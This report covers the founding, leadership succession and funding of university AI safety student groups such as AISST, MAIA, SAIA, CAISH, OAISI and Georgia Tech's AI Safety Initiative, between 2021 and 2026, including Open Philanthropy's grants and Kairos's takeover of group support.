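# University AI safety student groups: their founders, leaders and funders

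## How the first groups were founded, 2021 to 2023

University AI safety groups are student organizations that teach members about the dangers of advanced AI and steer some of them into careers working on those dangers. AI safety here means preventing serious harm from advanced AI through technical research or policy, and several groups call this AI alignment. Members read papers together, hear talks from researchers, try small research projects and get career advice. Some groups have grown large. Gaurav Sett founded the AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech in 2022. In April 2026 it had ten students on its executive board and more than 70 in its reading program each semester, and its members had published 13 papers at leading conferences in two years. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) says it has hundreds of members.

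Many of the first groups grew out of the student clubs of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it. In the movement's early years, members often advised graduates to earn a high salary and give much of it away, for instance to buy mosquito nets. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post article by Nitasha Tiku reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, recounts how AI gradually overtook global poverty among the movement's priorities. Members worried that AI posed an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or some equally permanent ruin.

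The EA clubs passed on their methods to the AI safety groups, as well as their concern about AI. The clubs believed in field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people so that a field grows. They usually did this through introductory fellowships, which are weekly reading and discussion courses that last several weeks. The standard fellowship for AI safety was AGI Safety Fundamentals, which Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, first put together in January 2021. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Students read for about two and a half hours a week, then met for 90 minutes in groups of four to six with a facilitator. They needed no background in computer science.

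### Why AI safety split off from the EA clubs

Some of the earliest evidence that AI safety could attract students on its own came from an EA club. Students founded Effective Altruism at Georgia Tech in August 2021, and from February to April 2022 the club ran the standard AI safety course for 33 people, about 30 of whom had never been involved with the club. About 15 finished the course planning to work in AI safety, according to Michael Chen, who worked on the program and cited it in 2022 to argue that other universities should do the same. The number of newcomers is stronger evidence of the subject's appeal than these plans, which may not have led to jobs.

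Chen recruited through university mailing lists and offered a free copy of *Human Compatible*, a book on AI risk, to anyone who filled in a one-minute form. Chen also suggested leaving the phrases "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of the publicity to look more mainstream.

At Oxford, the OxAI Safety Hub drew about 70 people to its first talk and had about 60 in the course. Imperial College's EA club ran a weekly paper discussion for 10 to 20 people, mostly master's and doctoral students. Chen knew of nine university groups that had run the standard course that spring: Oxford, Cambridge, Georgia Tech, Virginia, Northwestern, Mila (an AI institute in Montreal), MIT, Harvard and Stanford. Chen put the number of groups with any significant AI safety activity at 16, compared with more than 80 EA university groups worldwide, and raised it to about 30 in November 2022.

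Chen's counts include EA clubs that did AI safety on the side. The list behind the figure of 16 has 17 entries, 14 with EA in their names, so separate AI safety clubs were still the exception in the middle of 2022. Tiku's article, a year later, reports that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe over 18 months. That is lower than Chen's last figure, probably because it leaves out EA clubs that did AI safety on the side.

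Gabriel Mukobi, a computer science student and one of Stanford's organizers, wrote down why they wanted a separate club. During the 2021–22 year, Stanford's EA club had invited more AI speakers to its Monday dinners, held retreats on AI and run the standard course. Emails about an AI speaker brought in many people the organizers had never met. The club was too focused on EA for some of these visitors, who had known about the EA introductory fellowship and decided not to apply. Meanwhile, some regular members had begun to feel that the club was only about AI and had no room for other causes.

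Members who had read enough to think AI was the most pressing problem often had no idea how to help solve it. In spring 2022 the organizers decided to move most of the AI activities into a new group, Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA). Mukobi argued for the split on the grounds that people don't need an EA outlook to work on AI safety, and that parts of EA put off some students who would be good at the work. He still wanted to select for altruism and a sense of responsibility.

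Chen agreed that most computer science students think "effective altruism" sounds unrelated to their subject, but doubted that the choice of club mattered much overall. The Harvard organizers hoped for a more focused mission, room for people with different motives, and a different pitch. All of these decisions came before November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and disgraced its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, one of EA's largest donors. They therefore cannot have been attempts to get away from that scandal.

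Tiku's article notes that Mukobi didn't mention EA or longtermism (the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in what people do now) when he advertised a Stanford seminar to student mailing lists in September 2022, though the same email explicitly warned of human extinction, EA's most alarming claim. He may have wanted to hide the connection to EA, but the email is also roughly what one would expect from someone who believed the warning and thought that naming the movement would make it harder to persuade students.

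### Harvard: dinner, silence and a filter

The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST), now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), started after a semester of preparation. Students handed out copies of *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, ran reading groups and held weekly dinners, and so learned who was interested in AI. In spring 2022 they sent each of those people a personal email invitation and followed up, and nearly everyone accepted.

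It met on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30, with dinner. Members had no homework. They spent about half of each meeting reading the same material in silence, usually from printed copies, and then discussed it. They covered surveys of the field, attempts to work out what goes on inside language models, and "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Silent reading made meetings easy to plan and ensured that everyone had done the reading.

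The organizers admitted only people who were considering a career in the field, but did not require prior knowledge. They advised other universities to apply a similar standard even if it left them with about five members. Alexander (Xander) Davies, the student who led the effort, thought much of its success came from small things, such as messaging most members before most meetings, making sure the food was good and booking a fancy room.

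After three months the team had more than 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering AI safety careers, though the filter guaranteed most of that interest. The team deliberately presented AI safety as an interesting research problem and said little about existential risk in general on its website or in its meetings. But its first members had already heard a semester of such talk, and Davies gave that outreach much of the credit. Harvard's first semester is therefore weak evidence of how a purely technical pitch works on people without that earlier exposure.

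In March 2023, the team had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and a fellowship for roughly 50 other students. The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, called Davies the team's director and founder that month. He told the paper that he had come across arguments about the risks while doing machine learning research, and that he wanted to create "the intellectual community around AI safety research that I wish I'd had". His deputy director, Max Nadeau, was also in the class of 2023 and had been a guest lecturer in the first spring.

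"Founder" is a fair title for Davies, but he did not claim to have started the team alone. He wrote that he had "helped start" it and that it would not have happened without Fiona Pollack, Trevor Levin and "Nikola". The third is probably METR's Nikola Jurkovic, who has a Harvard degree and whom Mukobi thanked by full name for comments on the Stanford plan, but Davies gave only a first name.

### Autumn 2022 at Harvard and MIT

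At the start of the autumn semester, there was one reading group of about 15 Harvard and MIT students. Three months later, there were two large organizations, HAIST and MAIA, with an office at Harvard and joint programs. Their organizers published the results, including their mistakes, in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*.

| Program | Organizer | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory fellowship, in 13 weekly sections | Sam Marks | Over 230 applicants, about 130 enrolled, about 60 still attending near the end |
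| Research Fellows, matching students with mentors | Oam Patel | 20 students |
| Reading group on the science of deep learning, at MIT | Eric Michaud | About 8 active participants |
| Two retreats | Trevor Levin and Kuhan Jeyapragasan | 85 different people |
| Weekly socials at the Harvard office | Naomi Bashkansky | No figure published |
| Two AI governance fellowships | No organizer named | 15 at the start, 14 continuing |

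The striking number of applications followed a campaign that Davies and the others aimed at advanced mathematics and computer science students, through course mailing lists and friends who could recommend the program by direct message. The organizers presented alignment first as a set of unusual technical problems and only then as important for the world. This was a better test of the technical pitch than the spring had been, and the pitch worked, at least for getting people to apply.

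More than half of those who enrolled in the introductory fellowship had stopped coming by the time of the report. The organizers partly blamed the syllabus. Many participants liked the recent work on the inner workings of neural networks best, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had left. The governance fellowships lost one of their 15 participants, though such a small group may have attracted more committed students.

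Another drawback of a technical pitch is that it can attract students who find the problems interesting but don't share the organizers' worry about AI. One of the organizers said afterwards that many of the students who came to the research program were excited about AI and did not much care about safety. At the University of Southern California, where another organizer had helped start a group that same semester, students liked the coding assignments best, and many remained unconvinced that AI threatened human existence this century.

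The organizers were happiest with their facilitators, all but one of whom had done research on the topic of their reading group, and with the Harvard office, where students worked, ate and ran into researchers. They also kept reading during meetings, which meant stretching the standard course from seven meetings of 90 minutes to ten of two hours. The version they later released to other universities, *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, has eight meetings.

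MIT's programs lost participants at a significantly higher rate, although the organizers published no separate figures. They suggested several causes: MAIA had no office and met in scattered classrooms, it started later in the semester, fewer groups of friends joined together, and MIT students may dislike reading groups. It had also neglected advanced meetings for people who already knew the basics. Because these factors coincided, nobody can say which of them caused the higher dropout rate. The organizers planned to try to fix each of them the next semester, beginning with an office in February 2023.

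The Research Fellows program began only in late October, and most of its students did little research that term. One organizer guessed that six to ten projects were under way and that almost none of the participants had done research before. The organizer thought the program's main value was in training. More than a dozen people each spent over ten hours a week on the whole operation, and several worked on it almost full-time. Even so, they complained of duplicated work and of not knowing who was doing what.

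### Who founded MAIA

MAIA says it began in 2022 but names no founder. Kaivalya Hariharan, an MIT computer science and mathematics student who graduated in 2024, has the clearest claim to having founded it. Zero G Talent's *Kaivalya Hariharan*, a profile built on data from the start-up investor Y Combinator, lists Hariharan as "Founder of MAIA". Hariharan almost certainly wrote that description, since people usually write such profiles themselves, but nothing contradicts it.

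Other people clearly helped set up the MIT club. Jeyapragasan, who took a master's degree in computer science at Stanford in 2020, "set up AI safety programming at MIT and Harvard", according to Stanford EA's *Meet the Team*. A colleague on the autumn programs credited Davies with good judgment in building both groups. MIT also had some AI safety activity before the name MAIA was in common use. Chen's list from earlier in 2022 includes "EA at MIT / AI Safety at MIT", and MIT was among the nine places that ran the standard course that spring. It seems most likely that Hariharan founded the MIT club and that organizers working across both universities built much of what it offered in its first autumn. The two groups have stayed close, and the same nonprofit, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), now supports both.

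### Mukobi's plan for Stanford

It is clearer who founded the Stanford group, SAIA. Mukobi says on his website that he did, although the decision to split from the EA club was collective. His particular contribution was a plan, which he published in the summer of 2022. He credited Chen and Davies for the parts that worked and invited other universities to copy it.

Mukobi drew the plan as a tree in four stages, with the talent pool as the soil. In the first weeks of term, before students' calendars filled up, organizers would bring as many people as possible to an introductory session with free food and books. They would recruit far beyond EA circles, through mailing lists, other student clubs and short announcements at the start of lectures.

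The next stage, the roots or funnel, was a reading group on the standard course, technical or governance, where students would find out whether the work suited them. Mukobi expected many to leave at this point and did not mind, as long as they left because they had lost interest in the subject. He wanted to avoid losing promising students to boredom, busyness or feeling that they did not belong, so he planned reminders, careful matching of students to groups, and a shared spreadsheet where everyone could see who had done the reading.

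Students who finished, stayed interested and seemed promising to the organizers would become core members and enter the trunk, or pipeline, which was meant to retain them. Each core member would get regular one-to-one meetings, weekly working sessions with public goals, and help getting a job in the field. The branches were the network of professionals that members would eventually join. He hoped these professionals would come back to mentor the next students.

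He also worked out how many hours this would take an organizer in a normal week. Two reading groups of eight students each take four hours, five half-hour one-to-one meetings take two and a half, and one event takes three and a half. That makes ten hours for 16 course members and five core members, so four organizers could look after 64 course members and 20 core members.

Mukobi called this a very rough calculation, and said that most of the critical work fell before each term began. At his rate, the 130 course members at Harvard and MIT in the autumn would have needed about eight organizers, each working ten hours a week. The two groups used more than a dozen, some of them nearly full-time, as well as facilitators who were mostly doctoral students or professional researchers. Much of that time went into retreats, an office and other programs, so the comparison is loose. Still, a student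 who started a group expecting to work ten hours a week would probably have found that it took more. Mukobi advised against the plan for any university without either an established EA group or at least four part-time organizers.

Mukobi proposed to concentrate on students and "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", because he worried about the reputation of a public AI safety community among academics who thought the whole subject misguided. The line sounds conspiratorial as quoted in Tiku's article, but in the original he adds that the restraint would last until the group had a more solid reputation. Even so, the proposal lent support to a real criticism made by Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who helped teach a class on human extinction. He told Tiku that AI safety writing circulated on online forums in "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out".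 Timnit Gebru, formerly a co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, objected to the movement as a whole, arguing that it draws attention away from harms that AI already does.

In June 2023 Mukobi added a note at the top of his plan saying that SAIA's first year had been quite successful and that the group had "diverged significantly" from parts of it. He did not list the changes, but invited readers who wanted to know more to get in touch. SAIA's student-led seminar counted for course credit, and about 100 students had completed its introductory and intermediate discussions by the summer of 2023, the Anchorage Daily News reported. Interest rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it is hard to tell how much the plan contributed to the group's success.

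## Who has led the groups since, from Harvard to Oxford and beyond

The leading founders at Harvard and MIT had graduated by the summer of 2024, so the first groups needed new leaders soon after settling into a routine. Most turned to younger students. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH), in England, employs full-time staff instead, and the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) combines the two approaches. The record is incomplete, and the last known leaders at Harvard and Stanford held office in 2024.

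| Group | Founders | Leaders in between | Latest known leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISST, Harvard | Alexander Davies, with others | None known | Gabriel Wu, director, autumn 2024 |
| MAIA, MIT | Probably Kaivalya Hariharan | Unclear | Anna Krolik, director, June 2026 |
| SAIA, Stanford | Gabriel Mukobi, with others | None known | Gabriel Mukobi, president, April 2024 |
| CAISH, Cambridge | Unclear | Harrison, co-director, early 2025 | Justin Dollman, co-director, April 2026 |
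| OAISI, Oxford | Nick Marsh and Gracie Green | Rohan Selva-Radov, president, about spring 2025 | James Lester, president, February 2026 |
| AI Safety Initiative, Georgia Tech | Gaurav Sett | Unclear | Rocio Perales Valdes and Yixiong Hao, co-directors, April 2026 |

### Harvard and MIT

By early 2024 Gabriel Wu was director of AISST and Naomi Bashkansky was its director of technical programs. The group then had about 60 undergraduate and graduate members, up from 35 a year earlier, according to *Strategic Planning*, Harvard Magazine's profile of Bashkansky. A donor paid for its office, but Harvard had not yet recognized it as an official student organization.

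Bashkansky had run the weekly socials in autumn 2022, so Wu had help from at least one organizer from the founders' time. She co-ran the introductory reading group on technical research and taught machine learning at weekends to members who needed more background. She may also have influenced Wu's path to becoming director. He told the magazine that the year before, when he was probably heading for academia and couldn't see himself changing course, she had told him that someone with his abilities had a duty to do work that mattered, even if academia would be more comfortable.

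In autumn 2024 Wu was still director and Nikola Jurković was his deputy, according to AISST's (2024) review of its members' summer research. Jurković had just interned at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, so he is almost certainly the "Nikola" whom Davies thanked. Wu and Jurković had also surveyed 326 Harvard undergraduates about AI, and 40% agreed that the risk of extinction from it should be a global priority. Students who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond, but even 20% of the college would be many times AISST's membership.

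Wu, Jurković and Bashkansky were all in the class of 2025, as Davies and Nadeau had both been in the class of 2023. A group whose senior people are all in the same year can lose them in one summer. AISST evidently survived, because its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* invited applications for spring 2026, but it is unclear who took over from Wu.

At MIT, Anna Krolik was director of MAIA in June 2026, and Nixon Hanna ran the introductory fellowship. Five other people sat on the board and nine more were organizers. The faculty advisor was Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist known for his warnings about AI.

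In October 2026 MAIA reported more than 300 active members and over 1,300 people in its Slack workspace. Not all members are at MIT, since anyone in the Boston area with enough background can apply. The club met in scattered classrooms in 2022, but it now gives members 24-hour access to an office and free computing power. It has also become blunter about its concerns. In June it introduced itself as a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI", a description the 2022 organizers probably wouldn't have opened with. In October it described itself more mildly, as students "working to reduce risks from advanced AI".

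MAIA and AISST still hold a joint retreat every semester. *Are we cooked?* (edwardf8, 2026), by a Carnegie Mellon student, describes the March 2026 retreat, which brought together members of several universities' clubs and people from AI companies, nonprofits and government. A speaker from Anthropic asked the audience how likely AI was to kill more than a billion people under various kinds of regulation. Only one of the second day's speakers was an academic. The student had expected to disagree with a lot of what he heard, and he spent the bus ride back arguing about whether an academic career still made sense. He still planned to go to graduate school, but was less sure that AI wouldn't take over research first. He also met many people from other universities' clubs, which may be as useful to a small group as the talks.

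### Stanford after Mukobi

Mukobi's profile still described him as president of Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) in April 2024, nearly two years after he published his plan, though he may have handed over before then without updating it. It is unclear who succeeded him. The group was still active in June 2026, when it gave its mission as moving students into AI safety careers, building a community at Stanford and doing research.

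By August 2026, Stanford EA, the club that SAIA came from, was looking for new board members because earlier ones had begun to "take leave for career opportunities". SAIA may well lose leaders the same way, since it exists to get students into careers and its leaders are likely to be among the first students employers want. Board vacancies can therefore be a sign that a group is doing its job, though they also leave fewer people to run its activities.

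### CAISH and its salaried directors

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) runs courses, paper discussions with guest researchers and a six-week "Fast-Track" program. It is open to researchers and professionals as well as students. It is unclear who founded it. In early 2025 two full-time staff ran it and were looking for a third, according to its application form, *CAISH Full-Time Leadership*.

One of the two was a co-director who signed the job advertisement only as Harrison and had been in the job for about six months. The new leader would work for Meridian Impact, a community interest company (a British legal form for businesses with a social purpose). CAISH shared Meridian Impact's office, and the company's staff also helped with operations. The post paid about £45,000 to £56,000 a year and initially ran only from March to June 2025, although Harrison thought it very likely that the person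 could stay for another year.

That July CAISH was hiring again. *Join Cambridge AI Safety Hub's Leadership* (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2025) advertised a program manager job paying £50,000 to £56,000, on a contract of six to twelve months that CAISH strongly intended to renew if the work went well. Justin Dollman was a co-director by April 2026. It is unclear whether Harrison had left by then.

Harrison described the job as a mixture of operations, strategy, managing people and sometimes reading technical work. Its great attraction was that staff had almost complete freedom to run the programs they thought would do the most good. Harrison also argued that people in such jobs often shape AI safety more than an individual researcher does, for example by choosing which researchers become mentors. This was a recruitment pitch, but the claim is plausible and somewhat worrying, because it means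 that two or three people, some only months into the job, have a large say in what newcomers to the field work on.

Those mentors teach in CAISH's research program, Mentorship for Alignment Researchers (MARS), which matches students and people early in their careers with experienced researchers from AI companies, think tanks and universities. Participants start a project in Britain during a "sprint week" in July and continue it remotely until September. Dollman advertised more than 20 projects for the 2026 round in *Summer research fellowship for computer science students*. One was about whether a language model can predict facts about its own neurons, such as which layer they are in. Another, with a researcher from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, was about when an untrusted AI system should hand a task over to a trusted one.

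Dollman was writing to computer science students at the University of Florida, and CAISH was offering to fly promising applicants over, so CAISH is only partly a Cambridge student group. Students would also find it hard to run MARS themselves, because someone has to recruit mentors in the spring, when students have exams, and keep 20 projects moving through the summer, when many students are away.

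### Oxford's handovers

The OxAI Safety Hub of 2022 seems to have been a forerunner of OAISI. In the summer of 2024, members of the OxAI Safety and Governance team turned it into an independent organization, OAISI, according to the group's *About Us* page. They thought that Oxford needed a body devoted to AI safety, and that many students who would be good at the work had never come across the field.

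OAISI's *Current members*, which dates from about spring 2025, lists Nick Marsh and Gracie Green as co-founders. By then Green had left the committee, and Marsh was an advisor, on leave from his degree to work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The president was Rohan Selva-Radov, a second-year undergraduate in philosophy, politics and economics. James Lester, a master's student in economics, was an ordinary committee member who helped run the introductory programs.

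By February 2026, Lester was president of OAISI and Selva-Radov had become an advisor. Four of the five executive committee members had been on the earlier committee. This is the smoothest handover on record at any of the main groups, because the new president already knew the programs and the old one was still available to answer questions.

The fifth person was Juliana Eberschlag, the program manager, whom OAISI recommends newcomers contact first. Eberschlag's biography lists a philosophy degree from Queen's University in Canada but no course at Oxford, so the job is probably a staff post. In April 2026 Eberschlag and Lexi Scholefield were hosting most of the social events and the drop-in sessions for summer program applicants.

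Lester was in the first year of a two-year degree in spring 2025 and would normally have finished in summer 2026. OAISI has therefore probably had a new president since the autumn, though it is unclear who.

### Georgia Tech: volunteers all the way up

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative is the best-documented strong group outside the few most famous universities. It is also one of the most thoroughly student-run. In April 2026 its co-directors were two computer science students, second-year Rocio Perales Valdes and third-year Yixiong Hao, and a few faculty members advised them, according to Georgia Tech. Hao chose to run a group on the reasoning that one student can do little directly in the next few years but can persuade other capable people to work on AI safety.

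Hao had been co-director since at least the 2024–25 academic year, when Yixiong used the title in *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective*. That year's team also included Parv Mahajan and nine other volunteers, whom Hao and Mahajan (2025) thanked by first name in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*. Hao and Mahajan estimated that fewer than 20% of those who took the introductory fellowship became engaged members, but that over 90% of the organizers and engaged members had come through it, which makes it the group's main source of future leaders.

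A year later, the organizers Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) explained how they choose and train those leaders in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*. They recommend looking for unusually able and committed people during the fellowship and telling them that they would make good organizers. Candidates then do a two-week trial, mostly of practical work, which shows things an interview seldom does, such as how quickly they answer messages and whether they care enough to put in the hours. Those who pass are paired with an experienced organizer, and the two meet for 15 to 30 minutes every week or two. This teaches the newcomers how the group works and frees the experienced organizers from filling in finance spreadsheets.

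Ishan Khire, the first-named author, shows that the system can work. Khire joined as a first-year student, took the fellowship and, by July 2026, was helping to write the group's annual review. Several volunteers from the year before also helped write it.

Even so, a lot depends on Hao. The retrospective uses three success stories to argue for more one-to-one meetings, and Hao appears in all three. Mahajan, for instance, became an organizer within about a week of having dinner with Hao. The stories support the argument well, but they also suggest how much the group could lose when Hao graduates, which would normally be in 2027.

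The volunteers' main limit is time. In autumn 2025 they accepted about 80 of 244 applicants to the technical and policy fellowships, and they believe they turned away several excellent people for lack of capacity. They also set up six research projects with organizers as mentors, but expected only two to produce anything publishable, mainly because both participants and organizers were short of time. About 40 people joined self-study groups in machine learning, and only two of them still work with the initiative, which has replaced the self-study groups with workshops lasting two or three hours.

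The technical groups shrank to about half their starting size, while the policy groups kept about 85% of their members. Harvard and MIT had seen the same contrast in autumn 2022. The difference could be chance, but organizers of small technical fellowships at other universities should probably expect to lose members. Khire and colleagues now suggest starting each technical group with 10 to 12 people to end up with five or six.

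Georgia Tech's students have been less wary of professors than Mukobi was in his plan. In 2025 Hao and Mahajan complained that no professors at Georgia Tech had been actively interested in AI safety. The next year the organizers met individually with about eight new professors and got several research projects and a free conference room. At least six faculty members also promised, though only verbally so far, to contribute to an AI safety research center, and the dean of the College of Computing approved the idea. If the center opens, it will give AI safety work at Georgia Tech a base that doesn't depend on which students are enrolled.

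### Newer groups, and one in Singapore

Students keep starting groups at other universities. The AI Safety Student Association at Tufts, near Boston, started in spring 2025. Its first technical director, shepardrodgers, ran a fellowship for 12 people that autumn and decided to expand it because so many others wanted to join.

Miro Pluckebaum founded the Singapore AI Safety Hub, which, judging by its name, serves the whole city. According to Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, in November 2025 Pluckebaum was also working for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and helping to manage research at the initiative. With two other jobs, Pluckebaum probably leaves much of the daily work in Singapore to others.

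### Are staff better than students?

Staff don't graduate, which is an argument for hiring them, but in this small sample salaried leaders don't stay any longer than students do. The posts that CAISH advertised in 2025 had first contracts of between three months and a year, and Harrison was already a co-director after six months at most. Hao had led Georgia Tech's group for well over a year by April 2026, while taking a full load of courses.

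A staffed hub has an employer that remains when a director leaves. Meridian can keep its office open, sponsor visas and advertise for a successor. Leaders of a student group have to find their successors before they leave, and they may leave early. A University of Chicago organizer, replying to Hao and Mahajan, said that the students most serious about AI arriving soon tend to drop out of college, and that three at Chicago had done so.

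Employing three people at the salaries CAISH advertised would cost roughly £135,000 to £168,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub Operating Costs* puts one grant to CAISH at £164,884, which had to cover events, fellowships and retreats as well as salaries. Georgia Tech's organizers, by contrast, are volunteers.

In 2023 the Anchorage Daily News reported on a fellowship that could pay student leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus tens of thousands of dollars in expenses. That maximum is more than the top of CAISH's pay range for a full-time director in Cambridge, which was about $71,000 at the exchange rate of its grant.

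A group with paid staff can still depend on one person. CAISH had two full-time employees in early 2025, so one resignation would have halved its full-time staff, whereas MAIA had 16 people on its board and organizing team in June 2026. Having co-directors reduces this dependence, and both CAISH and Georgia Tech have them.

The groups probably work best when students recruit their classmates and paid staff keep things going between terms. Oxford seems to have adopted this arrangement with its program manager. In Boston, MAIA runs machine learning bootcamps outside term with the nonprofit CBAI. A small club with no such nonprofit nearby has to rely on volunteers, at least until it finds a funder.

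## Who has paid for the groups, 2022 to 2026

Most of the money for university AI safety groups has come from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give largely through their foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy began to prioritize AI risk in 2016, and by the summer of 2023 it had spent nearly half a billion dollars to bring people into the field, the Anchorage Daily News reported. That money paid for think tanks, prizes, scholarships and YouTube channels, and the student groups got only a small part of it.

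### From CEA to Open Philanthropy

Until 2022, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) paid people to run EA clubs at a short list of "focus universities". That year it stopped and referred the organizers to Open Philanthropy for funding. The head of CEA's groups team explained that the team had tried to serve established university clubs, new university clubs and city groups at once. Full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford had rated CEA's help at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.1 for help from elsewhere. CEA kept its University Group Accelerator Program, which helps new clubs start and had supported 32 of them in the previous six months.

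Open Philanthropy's replacement was the University Group Organizer Fellowship, which its staff members Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel presented in August 2022. It was open to organizers at any university, and covered groups on AI safety, forecasting and related subjects as well as EA. Bergal and Zabel mentioned the Harvard AI Safety Team as one of the new efforts that excited them. Zabel suspected that people in the field overrated EA philosophy as a route into it because most of them had come that way. Zabel argued that many people already feel that human extinction would be terrible and worth preventing, "no fancy philosophy needed".

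Bergal, who wrote the part about whom to fund, cared most that organizers were truth-seeking and understood their subject. Bergal thought ambitious organizers who didn't understand it could be riskier than unambitious ones, because they might misrepresent the ideas to more students. By August 2022 Open Philanthropy had offered money to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly.

The fellowship paid for organizers' time and for group expenses such as food. By late 2024, according to Open Philanthropy, undergraduates in the United States typically got $21 to $27 an hour, and other part-time organizers $25 to $32. Full-time organizers started at $5,500 to $7,000 a month, plus $10,000 a year for health insurance. Groups commonly got $2,000 to $40,000 a year for expenses.

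Most recipients were students who worked 15 hours a week or less. An undergraduate working 15 hours a week for a 30-week academic year would have earned at most about $12,000. The $80,000 that the newspaper reported in 2023 was therefore roughly a year's full-time pay, and few undergraduates could have received that much, even though hourly rates had once been somewhat higher.

Zabel defended generous pay by arguing, for example, that raising an organizer's wage from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it made the group five percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than middling. For someone who works 15 hours a week for 30 weeks, that raise costs $6,750. Open Philanthropy was apparently willing to pay at least $135,000 for each additional very strong group.

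Part of the reason was a survey of people working on the projects that Open Philanthropy valued most. Respondents gave EA groups 6–7% of the credit they gave to all EA-related influences on their careers, and most of that went to student groups. This share is small, but student groups are cheap compared with research institutes.

From 2022 to April 2024 the fellowship gave organizers about $5.9 million. Open Philanthropy lists more than 100 universities and other places where it supported groups, from Harvard to Lupane State University in Zimbabwe, so the average was roughly $50,000 per place. The total also covers EA clubs and other groups, so the amount that went to AI safety groups is unclear.

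### The groups' hosts in Boston and Cambridge

MIT is missing from the list, probably because Open Philanthropy funded MAIA through CBAI, which also supports Harvard's AISST. A nonprofit like CBAI can sign a lease, employ staff and take responsibility for a large grant, which students can rarely do on their own. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* records the largest grant, from October 2024, and Open Philanthropy made at least five others that helped the two groups.

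| Grant to CBAI | Purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| $1,170,000 | Running costs of AISST and MAIA | Good Ventures |
| $612,470 | Running costs and office space for MAIA | Good Ventures |
| $550,000 | AI safety education and outreach for Harvard students | Open Philanthropy |
| $387,741 | CBAI's outreach and teaching, including support for both groups | Open Philanthropy |
| $151,678 | Office for the Harvard group | Open Philanthropy |
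| $143,751 | Office rent for MAIA | Open Philanthropy |

Excluding the $387,741, which also paid for other work, these grants total about $2.6 million. That is almost half of what the fellowship gave to organizers in more than 100 places, so funding at Harvard and MIT is a poor guide to what a typical group can afford.

Meridian is the host in Cambridge, England. It gives more than 100 students, researchers and think-tank staff free use of an office with 30 desks. Good Ventures' *Meridian* records a three-year grant of £717,807 made in September 2024. CAISH, which belongs to Meridian, also received its own grant of £164,884 from Open Philanthropy. If that grant was meant to last a year, two full-time salaries at the rates CAISH advertised in 2025 would have used more than half of it.

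Oxford's group received much less for its premises. Longterm Wiki's *Oxford AI Safety Initiative* lists two Open Philanthropy grants totalling £23,575 for access to a shared office, though the group may have had other income.

### The end of pay for undergraduates

In December 2024, Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy announced two changes in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*. After December 31, EA clubs would have to apply to CEA again, and Open Philanthropy would no longer pay undergraduates who applied to the fellowship, whatever their group's subject. It would still cover the expenses of AI safety groups and pay graduate students and people who organized those groups full-time.

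Rose explained that funding university groups well takes an unusual amount of work and that Open Philanthropy wanted to hand its small grants to others. CEA already mentored EA organizers and ran retreats for them, so it knew them better. CEA (2024) agreed to pay for more of the groups' expenses. It did not start paying part-time organizers, though it was considering doing so.

Ending undergraduate pay was a harder decision. In Open Philanthropy's surveys, organizers reported that pay made them more motivated and effective, and that some could not have organized without it. But they also reported that other students often mildly or moderately disapproved of it, and some avoided the subject. Rose thought students who were already explaining unconventional ideas shouldn't have to defend their wages as well.

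Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that it made no sense to give up cost-effective grants in order to look frugal. Organizers would now have to explain why a club devoted to cost-effectiveness had compromised on it. Another commenter answered that Rose had shown only that paid organizers did more, not that the pay was good value. Fellow students' opinions also matter more to a club trying to recruit them than to most organizations.

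The stronger objection was about students without much money. One EA organizer called the grant "a game changer" and feared that only well-off students would be able to lead groups. Another commenter proposed paying only students in financial need, at normal campus wages. Paying only those students would probably have kept much of the benefit and drawn less disapproval, though Open Philanthropy would have had to check students' finances.

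### Kairos takes over

By then Kairos was already mentoring the leaders of AI safety groups. Agustín Covarrubias, who had led CEA's support for such groups, and Neav Topaz launched it in October 2024. Covarrubias and Topaz (2024) announced in *Introducing Kairos* that it would run an organizer mentoring program that had recently left CEA, and SPAR, which pairs beginners with experienced researchers. Open Philanthropy also granted Kairos $886,285 for advice, workshops and mentoring, according to Good Ventures.

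In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its own fellowship and handed most AI safety groups to Kairos. It had wanted to pass on these small grants earlier but had seen no clear candidate. It now thought that Kairos had a strong team and a good record, and that organizers benefited from more active support than Open Philanthropy had given them.

Kairos combined its mentoring and the grants in one program, Pathfinder. Each group starts with $500, and a mentor then helps the organizers draw up a budget for more (Covarrubias and Topaz, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, 2025). Organizers also get workshops, introductions to other organizers and a library of advice. Undergraduates aren't paid for their time. Graduate students can apply for a stipend, but only some get one. Experienced organizers who don't need a mentor can apply for money alone.

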